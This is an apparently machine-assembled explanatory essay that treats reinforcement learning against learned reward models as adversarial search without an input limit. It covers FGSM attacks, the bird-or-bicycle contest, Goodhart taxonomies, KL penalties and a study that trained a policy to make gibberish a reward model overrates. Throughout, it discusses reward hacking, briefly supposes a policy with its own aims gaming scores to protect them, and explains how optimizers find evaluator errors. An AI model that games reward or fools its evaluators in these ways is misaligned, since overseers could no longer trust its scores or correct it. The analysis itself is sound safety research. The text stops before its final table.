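# Optimizing against learned classifiers and reward models as adversarial search without an input limit

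## Learned evaluators and adversarial examples

AI developers often use one trained model to judge another. A chatbot produces an answer, a second network scores its quality, and training pushes the chatbot toward higher-scoring answers. The second network is a learned evaluator, meaning any trained model whose score an optimizer maximizes or uses to pick between outputs. Classifiers that flag harmful text can fill this role, and so can language models prompted to grade outputs (LLM judges). All of them make mistakes, and an overrated answer earns as much reward as one that deserves the same score. An optimizer that keeps raising the score will therefore tend to find the mistakes.

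People who attack image classifiers and spam filters deliberately look for mistakes of this kind. Adversarial robustness research, which studies these attacks, developed mostly around attackers who may change an ordinary input only slightly. An optimizer searching for answers that a learned evaluator will score highly has no such limit.

### Fitting a reward model and using its score

Some tasks come with a ready-made score, such as who won a chess game or whether a program passes its tests. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer or a tidy office, and asking a person to judge every attempt is too expensive. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a fictional office-cleaning robot that should throw out rubbish but keep anything that might belong to someone. The robot can ask people whether they lost something, but perhaps only occasionally. Developers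 therefore collect a limited number of human judgements and train a model to predict the rest.

A reward model is a learned evaluator that developers train on preference data so that it gives a response a numerical score. The data usually consist of comparisons, because people find it easier to choose between two answers than to grade one on a scale. A worker reads a prompt $x$ and two responses and picks the better one, $y_w$, over the worse one, $y_l$. The reward model $r_\phi(x, y)$ is a neural network with adjustable parameters $\phi$, and training lowers the logistic loss

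$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

averaged over all the comparisons. The function $\sigma$ turns the gap between the two scores into a predicted probability that a person prefers $y_w$. If both responses score the same, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If the preferred response leads by 2 points, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss drops to 0.13. If it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes hard to reverse the order.

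The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so a score of 3 means nothing on its own. The loss constrains the scores only on responses that somebody compared. Scores for other responses are extrapolations, which may be accurate for responses similar to the compared ones and arbitrary for very different ones.

The policy is the model that developers want to improve, treated as a probability distribution over outputs given a prompt or situation. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy samples a response, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. After many thousands of updates, the policy can produce responses that it would almost never have produced at the start. Most developers limit this drift by penalizing the KL divergence, which measures (in nats) how far the policy's distribution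 has moved from where it was before optimization.

Best-of-n uses the same score but takes less compute. The developer draws $n$ outputs from a policy, say 16, and keeps the one that the evaluator scores highest. No weights change, so the chosen output is always something the unmodified policy could plausibly have written. Planners also use evaluators. A planner goes through candidate sequences of actions, predicts where each one leads, and picks the sequence whose outcome scores best. Its evaluator is often a value function, a model that estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation.

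### Adversarial examples and the input budget

An adversarial example is an input, found by search, that causes a model to make an error it does not make on ordinary inputs. The term took hold after 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues took images that a leading classifier labelled correctly and made it mislabel them by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to see. The best-known illustration, reproduced in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), is a photograph of a panda that a classifier labels "gibbon" after such a change.

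Ian Goodfellow and colleagues made the panda image with the fast gradient sign method, which they introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Let $x$ be the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the classifier's weights and $L$ the loss that training had minimized. The attack computes

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error. The attack needs only one pass through the network, and it shifts every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in that direction. Unlike training, which uses gradients to adjust the weights and lower the loss, the attack keeps the weights fixed and changes only the input. A maxout neural network misclassified 89.4% of the images that Goodfellow and colleagues produced this way, with an average confidence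 of 97.6%.

The input budget $\epsilon$ limits how far an attacker may change a starting input. In this case no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$, written $\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. Other budgets limit the total change across all pixels. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes an iterated version of the one-step method that outperforms it by taking many smaller steps and clipping the result to stay within $\epsilon$. A larger budget does not always make the single-step attack more effective. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports error rates between 63% and 69% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for every $\epsilon$ from 2 to 32.

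Attacks are given a budget partly for stealth, but there is also a practical reason, which Google's Brown and Olsson (2018) explain in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*. If the change is small, researchers can assume that the correct label has not changed. A slightly altered image of a panda still shows a panda, so a computer can check thousands of attacks without anyone looking at the images. Without a budget, a person has to decide what each image shows.

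The main defence is adversarial training, which means training a model on inputs found by searching for ones that fool it. Szegedy and colleagues observed that this made networks more robust. The fast gradient sign method later made it practical, because a developer can generate an altered copy of each training image in one pass and train the classifier to label that copy correctly.

Defences are hard to test because the result depends on whether the attacker or the defender moves first. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that any attack procedure fixed in advance defines a distribution of inputs, so a defender who moves second can collect samples from it and train on them. The attacker has the advantage when they move second and can use the defender's own parameters, as Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner did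 when they broke many published methods for detecting adversarial examples. An attack designed or optimized against the particular defence under test is called an adaptive attack, and testing a defence only against older, fixed attacks gives little evidence that it is robust. A policy in training against a frozen reward model also moves second (the next section gives the formal correspondence).

### Reward hacking and the rules of the game

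In a 2016 paper, Amodei and colleagues brought the worry about optimizers into mainstream machine learning under the name reward hacking. They meant cases where a clever, easy solution formally maximizes the objective a designer wrote down but defeats its purpose. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for an environment free of messes might switch off its own vision so that it finds none, or cover the messes with something it cannot see through. Neither trick needs a learned evaluator, and most of the paper concerns objectives in general. But one of the remedies it lists is counterexample resistance, which means hardening the learned parts of a reward function with methods such as adversarial training. This is an early example of AI safety work borrowing a tool from the study of adversarial examples.

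Robustness researchers, meanwhile, were starting to doubt their own rules. In May 2018 Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, dropped the starting image and used a generative model to synthesize adversarial images from scratch. Two months later Gilmer and colleagues published a broader criticism. They had looked for real attackers who would have to keep their changes invisible, and argued that the defence papers mostly studied toy games unconnected to any specific security concern. In place of a single budget they distinguished five sets of moves that an attacker might have:

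- Indistinguishable perturbation. The attacker receives an ordinary input and may change it only in ways that a person cannot detect.
- Content-preserving perturbation. The attacker receives an ordinary input and may change it visibly as long as the content survives. Someone streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter can crop the picture or film a television screen, and the viewers will put up with it.
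- Non-suspicious input. The attacker may submit anything that would strike a person as a real input, such as a voicemail that also triggers a home voice assistant.
- Content-constrained input. The attacker may submit anything that carries a required payload. Malware has to keep working, whatever it looks like.
- Unconstrained input. The attacker may submit anything.

Gilmer and colleagues object specifically to inferring that a system is secure because it is robust to small changes. They exempt older work on spam and malware, some of which had justified its threat models, and they accept that small perturbations are worth studying for reasons other than security. They also admit that their voice-assistant case needs extra assumptions, such as that a person is listening and that the device makes no audible reply. *Rethinking Adversarial Examples* (Jabary, 2025), a thesis based partly on a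 survey of the research, again concludes that imperceptibility is not enough to characterize real threats.

Gilmer and colleagues also remark in passing that adversarial robustness is an instance of Goodhart's Law, which says that a metric stops being useful once people optimize for it. If that is right, a reward model under optimization and an image classifier under attack have the same problem. A policy would fall nearest the unconstrained end of their taxonomy, since it has no starting answer it must stay close to.

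### The bird-or-bicycle contest

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, September 2018) proposed a public contest without an input budget. Its co-authors included Goodfellow, who also co-wrote the Gilmer paper, and Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. To show how little the usual budget covers, the paper estimated that only about one in $10^{4494}$ possible images lies within a standard budget (16 brightness steps out of 255) of at least one ImageNet test image. The printed formula gives a figure closer to one in $10^{47354}$. But nearly all possible images are noise, so neither figure measures how many useful attacks lie outside the budget.

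The task was to tell birds from bicycles, which people do easily. A defender submitted a model that answered "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers received the model's code and weights, so they could adapt every attack to it, and they could submit any image. At least three human judges looked at each image. A single image broke the defence if all the judges agreed that it unambiguously showed a bird and the model confidently called it a bicycle, or the reverse. The organizers excluded unclear cases, such as a bird riding a bicycle, to make the task as easy as possible for defenders.

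A model that always abstained would never make a confident mistake, so each entry also had to label at least 80% of a private set of clean images correctly. Half of the prize money would go to the first defence to survive 90 days, and attackers who broke a defence would share the other half. Because people had to check the images, each team could submit only ten attacks a day.

The organizers first ran a warm-up in which defenders faced three fixed attacks: two that optimize pixels within a budget and one that rotates and shifts the image. Brown and colleagues expected worthless defences to pass, and built one to show this. It adds a little random noise to the image and reports only yes or no for each class. The noise keeps moving the decision boundary, which defeats the pixel attack that works by following it. The other pixel attack fails because yes-or-no answers leave no gradient to estimate.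 The defence doesn't make the classifier any better at recognizing birds, and an attacker who reads the code can average over the noise and attack the raw scores directly.

The warm-up did have a serious winner. A copy of the project's README kept by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists an undefended image classifier with 1.6% and 4.0% accuracy under the two pixel attacks. An adversarially trained model that Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted in December 2019 scored 100% on all of the attacks. Both models were scored at 80% coverage, so each could decline to classify the fifth of images it was least certain about. According to a status note from April 2020, the organizers were verifying Qin and Uesato's entry and preparing to launch the full contest.

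The part of the contest that would have tested the idea by letting attackers submit anything seems never to have launched, and Qin and Uesato's perfect score applies only to fixed attacks. The code last changed on September 17, 2020, according to a listing titled *unrestricted adversarial examples* that was updated in December 2025. The project's issue record on Ecosyste.ms shows that visitors later asked "Has this contest been abandoned ?" and what its current status was. It is unclear whether the organizers formally called it off. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) describes a contest that did run and also used human scoring. But that contest required each altered image to keep the meaning of the original, so in the terms of Gilmer and colleagues it tested content-preserving changes.

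### Evaluators that withstand optimizers

The contest was also tied to AI safety through Open Philanthropy, whose account now holds its code. The funder recommended $330,000 over three years for Dawn Song's work at UC Berkeley on adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety". Catherine Olsson, one of the contest's authors, was an investigator on that grant.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Jan Leike and colleagues, 2018), published two months after the contest proposal, lists the reward model's vulnerability to adversarial inputs as one potential source of reward gaming, in which an agent collects high reward for behaviour nobody wanted. Many later discussions omit the paper's qualification that the agent may not be able to give the reward model arbitrary inputs, since it has to produce the fooling observations through its actions in an environment. Leike and colleagues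 say that a better reward model solves the problem in principle, but whether this works in practice is, they write, one of the biggest open questions and possibly the greatest weakness of their approach.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt, 2021) turned this connection into a request for research. Schulman and Steinhardt had worked on the 2016 paper, and Carlini on the contest. The paper considers a neural network that defines a learned utility function and a second network trained to maximize it. Optimization pushes the second network to find and exploit any error in the first, much as an attacker looks for adversarial examples. The paper concludes that learned reward functions need to be adversarially robust and regularly tested for exploitable loopholes. It also repeats the complaint about small perturbation budgets, using malware as its example,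 since a malicious file does not have to resemble any harmless one as long as the detector misses it.

A theoretical result from the following year makes the request look both more urgent and harder to meet. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) calls a pair of reward functions unhackable if raising the expected score on one can never lower it on the other. The paper proves that, over the set of all possible policies, only trivial pairs are unhackable. If so, a better evaluator is not enough, and developers must also restrict the policies or the amount of optimization, or give up optimizing a reward. But the theorem covers all policies, and a training run visits very few of them, so it does not establish how soon a real policy will reach the evaluator's errors or how bad those errors will be.

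Both fields had arrived at a partly empirical question. When the attacker is a training run with no input limit, how much of that freedom does it use, and which defences built for human attackers still work against it?

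## Training against an evaluator, written as an attack

An attack on an image classifier and a training run against a reward model are both searches over the inputs of a fixed network. The attacker with an input budget solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, c)$$

where $x$ is an ordinary image, $c$ its correct label, $\delta$ the change to the pixels, $\theta$ the classifier's weights and $L$ its loss. A developer who trains a policy $\pi$ against a reward model $r_\phi$ solves

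$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)} \big[\, r_\phi(x, y) \,\big]$$

where $x$ is now a prompt from a collection $D$, $y$ is a response from the policy, and the expectation averages over both. The score $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the proxy reward, meaning the number that the optimizer receives. The gold reward $g(x,y)$ is the quality that the developer wanted, or a stronger measure that stands in for it in an experiment.

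| | Attack within a budget | Training against an evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Search variable | The change $\delta$ to one image | The policy $\pi$, which answers every prompt |
| Objective | The classifier's loss on the correct label | The average proxy reward |
| Constraint | No pixel moves by more than $\epsilon$ | None, or a penalty on drift from the starting policy |
| Test of success | The label changes while the content does not | Proxy reward rises while gold reward falls |

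### Comparing the terms

The attacker searches over inputs and the developer over probability distributions, but this matters less than it seems to. An average cannot exceed the largest number that goes into it, so the best average score available on a prompt is the score of the single highest-scoring response:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;=\; \max_{y} \; r_\phi(x,y)$$

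A policy earns the highest average reward by always giving the highest-scoring response. Perfect, unconstrained training would therefore end at exactly the response that an attacker with no limit on the input would pick.

Real training stops well short of this, and it also moves differently. An image attacker differentiates through the classifier to find out which way to push each pixel. Text consists of tokens (words or pieces of words), which cannot shift by a small amount, so developers usually update the policy's weights $\psi$ with an estimate that needs only the scores:

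$$\mathbb{E}\big[\, r_\phi(x,y)\, \nabla_\psi \log \pi_\psi(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

Training pushes up the probability of each sampled response in proportion to its score. In practice, developers first subtract an average score, so that below-average responses become less likely. A response that the policy never samples has no effect on the update, however highly the reward model would have scored it.

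An attacker with an input budget can also be a policy trained by reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning does not separate the two problems. *CIVA* (2026), a paper on attacking agents that act on images, describes an older attacker of this kind called PA-AD. At each moment, PA-AD takes the image that the victim agent is about to receive, outputs a change to it, and earns the negative of the victim's reward. Its update rule is the same estimate as above. Unlike chatbot training, though, the method projects every change back into the $\epsilon$-ball before the victim receives the image.

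The objectives differ in a less obvious way. Suppose the proxy and gold rewards are on the same scale, and write

$$r_\phi(x,y) = g(x,y) + e(x,y)$$

where $e$ is the evaluator's error. Near a labelled image the true content stays constant, so $g$ does not move and anything the attacker gains must come from $e$. A policy with free choice of output can gain from both terms. That is why reinforcement learning from human feedback improves chatbots at all, since some of the climb is real. It is also why nobody can tell from a rising score how much of the rise is error.

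Success is also defined differently. In the bird-or-bicycle contest, a single confident mistake was enough to break a model, though Brown and colleagues let models abstain. Most reward models cannot abstain, so they give even nonsense a score. One overrated response is also little evidence about a training run as a whole. Developers care about average performance and worry about overoptimization, where further optimization raises the proxy reward while the gold reward falls.

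### The label problem

Within an input budget, an altered image inherits the label of the original, and adversarial training depends on this. Aleksander Madry and colleagues wrote the defender's task as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,c)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, c) \Big]$$

The inner maximization uses the label $c$ for the altered image $x+\delta$, although nobody has looked at that image. The version for a reward model would first search for the response $y^*$ that scores highest, and then adjust $\phi$ to bring $r_\phi(x,y^*)$ closer to $g(x,y^*)$. But $y^*$ need not resemble any response that a person has graded, so there is no existing label to reuse, and somebody has to supply the gold reward for $y^*$ itself.

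The direct solution is to ask people, as the bird-or-bicycle organizers planned to, but that is slow and expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they treated as the gold standard. They had it label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of them. The gold model can then grade any response the policy produces, at almost no cost. But the experiments treat the gold model's mistakes as correct, so they measure how far a small model's score diverges from a larger model's, and only indirectly how far either diverges from human judgement.

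Another option is to build the label into the attack. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) does this for process reward models, which score each step of a piece of reasoning. A generator alters a correct step to make it incorrect, and the reward model has to judge whether the altered step is correct. The label is supposed to be "incorrect" by construction, but the generator can also reword a step and leave it valid. Penalizing the reward model for accepting that step would train it to reject valid reasoning. Both models' payoffs therefore depend on whether the step is actually valid, and something other than the two models has to determine that.

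*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by searching only for outputs whose quality nobody would dispute. If a reward model prefers a string of unrelated word fragments to a careful answer, no panel is needed to confirm the error. The bird-or-bicycle organizers discarded ambiguous pictures for the same reason. This is a good way to demonstrate errors, but it leaves out fluent, subtly wrong answers, for which developers most need labels and have the most trouble getting them.

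### Selecting on noise

An unbiased evaluator can still overrate the candidate it scores highest. Suppose every score equals the true value plus a random error that averages zero. Among many candidates, the one with the highest score will tend to be good, but its error will also tend to be positive. Its score is therefore too high on average, even though the average score over all candidates is right. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. The entry *Goodhart's Curse* credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, with combining it with Goodhart's Law. The resulting claim is that even neutral optimization of a proxy, with no hostile party involved, seeks out the places where the proxy is too high.

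The size of the effect is easy to work out if everything is normally distributed. Let the true value $V$ and the error $E$ be independent standard normals and let the score be $S = V + E$. The score then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages about 3.24, so the best score among 1,000 outputs averages $3.24 \times 1.41 \approx 4.6$. Gao and colleagues give the formula for how much of a high score is real. With both means at zero it reduces to

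$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S = s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

The true value and the error both have variance 1, so on average half of the winning score is true value, and the chosen output's true value averages about 2.3. Selecting on true value instead would give an average of 3.24. If the error's standard deviation were 2, only a fifth of the winning score would be true value on average.

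This result is disappointing but not dangerous. The score is 4.6 and the true value only 2.3, but that is still far above the zero that a random output would have. With a million draws the true value would be about 3.4. Under these assumptions the expected true value always rises with the score, however hard anyone optimizes. Gao and colleagues saw gold reward first rise and then fall, so they concluded that their noise must break the assumptions or that something other than noise was at work. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that whether over-optimizing a measure is merely useless or harmful depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal.

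*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they act in, calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the correct discount for a noisy score. In the example, the developer would halve every score. This corrects the expectation but doesn't change which output the developer chooses, because the highest score is still the highest. A Bayesian discount changes the ranking only if some outputs have noisier scores than others, and then the developer has to know which ones.

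### Errors that drift reaches, and errors that only a search reaches

Reward models also go wrong because developers train them on some kinds of response and use them on others. Suppose the training comparisons cover answers of up to 500 words, and the longer answer usually wins within this range. The model may extrapolate and keep adding points for length at 5,000 words, even though any reader would have given up by then. Nearly every output of that length would then score too high, so a policy could benefit just by drifting towards longer outputs, without having to find a special one.

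But an input far from the training data will not necessarily score high. Zhang and colleagues gave random sequences of 2,048 tokens to Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which topped a public ranking of reward models. The sequences averaged −3.42, while reference answers by OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged +17.48, and no sequence scored higher than its reference. If the model gave arbitrary scores of any size to inputs far from its training data, a few of these sequences should have scored high.

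The researchers then searched for gibberish that the reward model would score highly. They had a language model write responses, replaced each token with another according to a fixed table, which turned fluent text into gibberish, and trained the language model by reinforcement learning on the resulting scores. With one table, 97.6% of the gibberish responses scored above the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. With a second table, all 800 did, at an average of +43.78. The search used only the reward model's scores, not its weights or gradients, and it found very large errors that random sampling misses.

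It is less clear how often an ordinary training run would find them. The replacement table makes the policy output gibberish from the first step, and Zhang and colleagues switched off the KL penalty that normally keeps a policy near its starting point. A chatbot starts out writing sensible prose and would have to get through a lot of low-scoring nonsense to reach the high-scoring kind. Uniformly random tokens are also a crude baseline, because a scrambled answer keeps the repetitions of ordinary writing and might score differently from them before any training.

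Extending the normal example shows why the method of search matters. The ordinary outputs stay as they were, but there is now also a class of outputs that the starting policy produces once in a million draws, each with a score of 20 and a true value of −10. Best-of-n will choose such an output whenever one appears among the n draws, because 20 is about 14 standard deviations above an ordinary score.

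| Outputs drawn | Chance that the draws include a rare output | Average true value of the choice, ordinary outputs only | Average true value with the rare class added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2.29 | 2.28 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 2.72 | 2.60 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 3.10 | 1.85 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 3.44 | −5.06 |

The class has almost no effect at best-of-1,000, so a developer who tested the evaluator that way would call it sound. The class starts to cause problems somewhere past 10,000 draws.

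Whether a learner finds the rare outputs depends on how the evaluator scores the outputs between them and the ordinary ones. Suppose the rare outputs are those with six particular features, each of which appears independently in one output in ten, so that all six coincide once in a million. Suppose also that each feature alone adds half a point to the score and nothing to the true value. This hardly changes best-of-1,000. But a learner makes high-scoring outputs more likely, so all six features become more common at once. By the time each appears in a third of outputs, all six coincide in one output in 729, and about three in four batches of 1,000 contain an output that scores 20. From then on, the updates favour that combination over everything else.

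A simplified model of training can be used to estimate how quality changes along the way. It multiplies the probability of every ordinary output by $e^{\lambda r}$ and lets $\lambda$ grow. The features reach a frequency of one third at $\lambda \approx 3$, when the ordinary outputs have an average true value of 3. The developer would therefore see real improvement, beyond what best-of-1,000 could deliver, and then a collapse towards −10.

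If the single features did not affect the score, the learner would get no reward for adding them one at a time. Zhang and colleagues trained on 512 responses per update (64 prompts with eight responses each), and at that rate a learner would draw a one-in-a-million output about once every 1,950 updates. One such draw may not be enough, because an update with a small learning rate barely changes the odds of drawing it again. I suspect most real reward model errors lie between these two cases, but that is a guess this arithmetic cannot confirm.

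### What "adversarial" means in Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the ways a measure can fail under optimization into four types. Garrabrant's earlier post, *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, which he now calls deprecated, had three. In the paper's formal version, a "regulator" (whoever uses the measure) has a goal $G$ and a metric $M$, and allows only states of the world in which $M$ is at least some threshold.

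- Regressional: the metric equals the goal plus noise, and selecting on the metric selects on the noise. This is the optimizer's curse.
- Extremal: selection pushes the world into a region where the old relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. Either the regulator fitted too simple a model to a limited range, or the relationship itself changes past some point, as when a wind gauge reads low above the speeds it was built for.
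- Causal: the regulator intervenes on something and breaks the link between metric and goal. A teacher who alters the test scores raises the metric without anyone learning more.
- Adversarial: an agent with goals different from the regulator's causes the failure.

*Embedded Agency* likens the difference between the regressional and extremal types to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Its regressional example is a coach who drafts basketball players by height alone and would usually get decent players, though perhaps not the best ones. The extremal example is Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, who needed leg braces to walk.

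The overrated long answer is an extremal case in Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy. It may also be causal, if effort makes human answers both longer and better and a policy adds the length without the effort. The one-in-a-million class is extremal too, since the relationship between score and value changes abruptly at very high scores. But the taxonomy doesn't distinguish best-of-1,000 from a policy in training. Its regulator sets a threshold and gets every state above it, so the taxonomy doesn't consider whether a particular search can reach a state, which may be the most important question for a policy in training.

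Training against a reward model closely resembles an adversarial attack, but this doesn't make it adversarial Goodhart, because the two terms use "adversarial" differently. An adversarial example is called that because someone found it by searching for errors. Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent that already had a different goal. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) illustrates it with electricity markets that set prices by a known optimization procedure. The owner of a power plant can schedule maintenance to move the price, as Enron did. Enron's goal of making money didn't depend on the pricing procedure.

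A policy fresh from pretraining has no obvious counterpart to Enron's profit. The closest match in the 2018 paper is what Manheim and Garrabrant call a non-causal cobra effect, after the story that colonial authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them. The regulator changes the agent's goal from $G_{A_0}$ to

$$G_{A_R} = G_{A_0} + M_R$$

where $M_R$ is the regulator's metric, and the agent's own selection pressure then brings on extremal failure or makes the regressional kind worse. If the policy begins with no goal of its own, the first term is zero and only the metric remains. What is left is the ordinary statistical problem with a much harder optimizer behind it. Gao and colleagues likewise did not expect their experiments to capture the adversarial type. That would change if a policy came to have aims of its own and produced high-scoring outputs in order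 to protect them.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial category is too broad and that it is defined by agents while the others are defined statistically, though it adds that its author has more or less come to accept the difference in definition. I think the second objection has some merit for training runs. The same policy, reward model and bad output would fall under different types depending on whether someone attributes a goal to the policy, even though doing so doesn't change the score.

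### Ironing out the squiggles

If evaluators fail under search because the set of outputs they score as good has an irregular shape, perhaps developers can smooth it out. Zack M. Davis considered this in his 2024 essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles*. He starts from the worry that a network can agree with people on practically every natural image and still have learned a strangely shaped category. In one of his examples, Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to distinguish points on two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3. It made no errors on 10 million fresh samples, yet its boundary between the spheres was an ellipsoid with most of its axes wrong, so parts of the spheres lay on the wrong side. These errors occur on the same distribution the network was trained on, so they don't involve extrapolation.

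The hopeful half of the essay is about adversarial training. When Madry and colleagues attacked a classifier of handwritten digits that they had trained this way, the attack had little success until the changes were large enough to see. It then made changes that a person would make, such as deleting part of a 9 to turn it into a 7 or a 4. Guy Gaziv and colleagues trained photograph classifiers against changes of total size up to 10, attacked them with changes of up to 30, and showed the results to people for at most 0.8 seconds. The altered images also changed what people saw, while random changes of the same size did not. For comparison, two typical photographs from the same collection are about 130 apart. Davis, who calls his reading inexpert, thinks better and perhaps more expensive methods may be able to remove the squiggles. He thinks this matters a lot, because it is not safe to search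 very hard against a function even if it is nearly always right about which actions look good. He also quotes Yudkowsky, who in 2018 named the difficulty of robust machine learning as one of his two critical disagreements with Paul Christiano.

I find the Gaziv result impressive, but it doesn't cover training a policy against an evaluator. All of those attacks start from a labelled photograph and stay within about a quarter of the distance to a different one, whereas a policy has no starting photograph.

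The first reply under the essay makes a version of this point. Adversarial training needs a model of what the adversary is allowed to do, and if the adversary is a very capable system optimizing the world, the answer may be "anything". It also needs labels, which can't be copied from a nearby example if the adversary can do anything. Asking people to label arbitrary situations would be slow, and it might also be unreliable. Davis finds Gaziv and colleagues' experiment encouraging about networks, but its images fooled people too.

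Another commenter observed that an exploit and a brilliant unconventional solution can be the same from the AI's side, and that developers are under economic pressure to build systems that find brilliant solutions. In the decomposition above, both are outputs with a surprisingly high $r$, and they differ only in $g$.

Davis had also pointed out that image generators produce faces without forgetting the nostrils, which suggests that learned models capture human concepts better than early writers on AI risk feared. The objection was that trouble should be expected when someone asks for a sample with an extremely high reward, which amounts to optimization, rather than when a model draws a typical sample. Suppose that one trajectory in a googol scores above 7 and a developer trains a model on a million random ones. With near certainty, none of the million scores above 7, so the training loss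 gives almost no information about what the model will produce when asked for a trajectory that scores 30. The one-in-a-million class in the worked example is a mild case of this problem.

There was less agreement about whether the categories that matter have a learnable boundary. One commenter thought that the success of a business plan could depend so sensitively on its details that no classifier would be robust, and that this matters only once somebody picks the plan adversarially. Davis disagreed, replying that a function from plans to profits exists and that failing to approximate it is a limitation of the tools.

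A Go program that learns by playing itself automatically gets a correct label for every finished game, because the rules determine who won. KataGo, a very strong program trained mainly in this way, still loses to opponents that search for its mistakes. Correct labels evidently help only for the positions that training reaches.

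## What limits the search when any output is allowed

A policy in training starts from a reference policy, the policy before optimization, which gives some probability to every possible output. There is no original output to stay close to, but the usual KL penalty limits how far the probabilities move from the reference. This limit is loose because the penalty averages the movement over everything the policy produces.

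### The KL penalty

For a reference policy $\pi_0$ and a trained policy $\pi$, the divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat. An unchanged policy has a divergence of 0. A policy that always gives one particular answer, where the reference policy gave it half the time, has a divergence of $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. Developers subtract the divergence from the reward and train the policy to solve

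$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The penalty coefficient $\beta$ sets how much the reward must increase to offset each additional nat of divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes the penalty's main purpose as keeping the policy near the outputs on which the reward model was trained, where its errors should be small. Developers often adjust $\beta$ during training to hold the divergence near a target, which makes the penalty act more like a fixed limit.

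The penalized problem has an exact solution, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) state in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*:

$$\pi^*_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The simplified model of training in the previous section used the same formula, with $\lambda = 1/\beta$. The formula multiplies each output's probability by a factor that depends only on its score, so a high enough score can make up for a low probability, however unlikely the output was originally. No output is strictly out of reach, because a language model normally gives every possible sequence of tokens a positive probability.

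### What a rare output costs

Suppose the reference policy produces some output with a tiny probability $q$. A new policy copies the reference policy most of the time but gives this one output in a fraction $\alpha$ of cases. Its divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \alpha \log\frac{\alpha}{q} + (1-\alpha)\log(1-\alpha)$$

If the output had a probability of one in a billion and now appears 1% of the time, the divergence is $0.01 \times \log(10^7) - 0.01$, or about 0.15 nats. The output has become ten million times more common, with less than a quarter of the divergence in the coin-flip example above. Starting with a rarer output changes little, since an output with a probability of $10^{-18}$ can reach 1% with a divergence of 0.36 nats. Producing the output often requires much more divergence. For the one-in-a-billion output, the divergence is 1.7 nats if it appears 10% of the time and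 20.7 nats if it appears every time.

An image budget would have the same weakness if it limited the average change over a hundred pictures, because the attacker could replace one picture entirely and leave the other ninety-nine unchanged.

The worked example from the previous section, in which one output in a million scores 20 but has a true value of −10, shows what this does to a penalized policy. The exact solution gives these averages:

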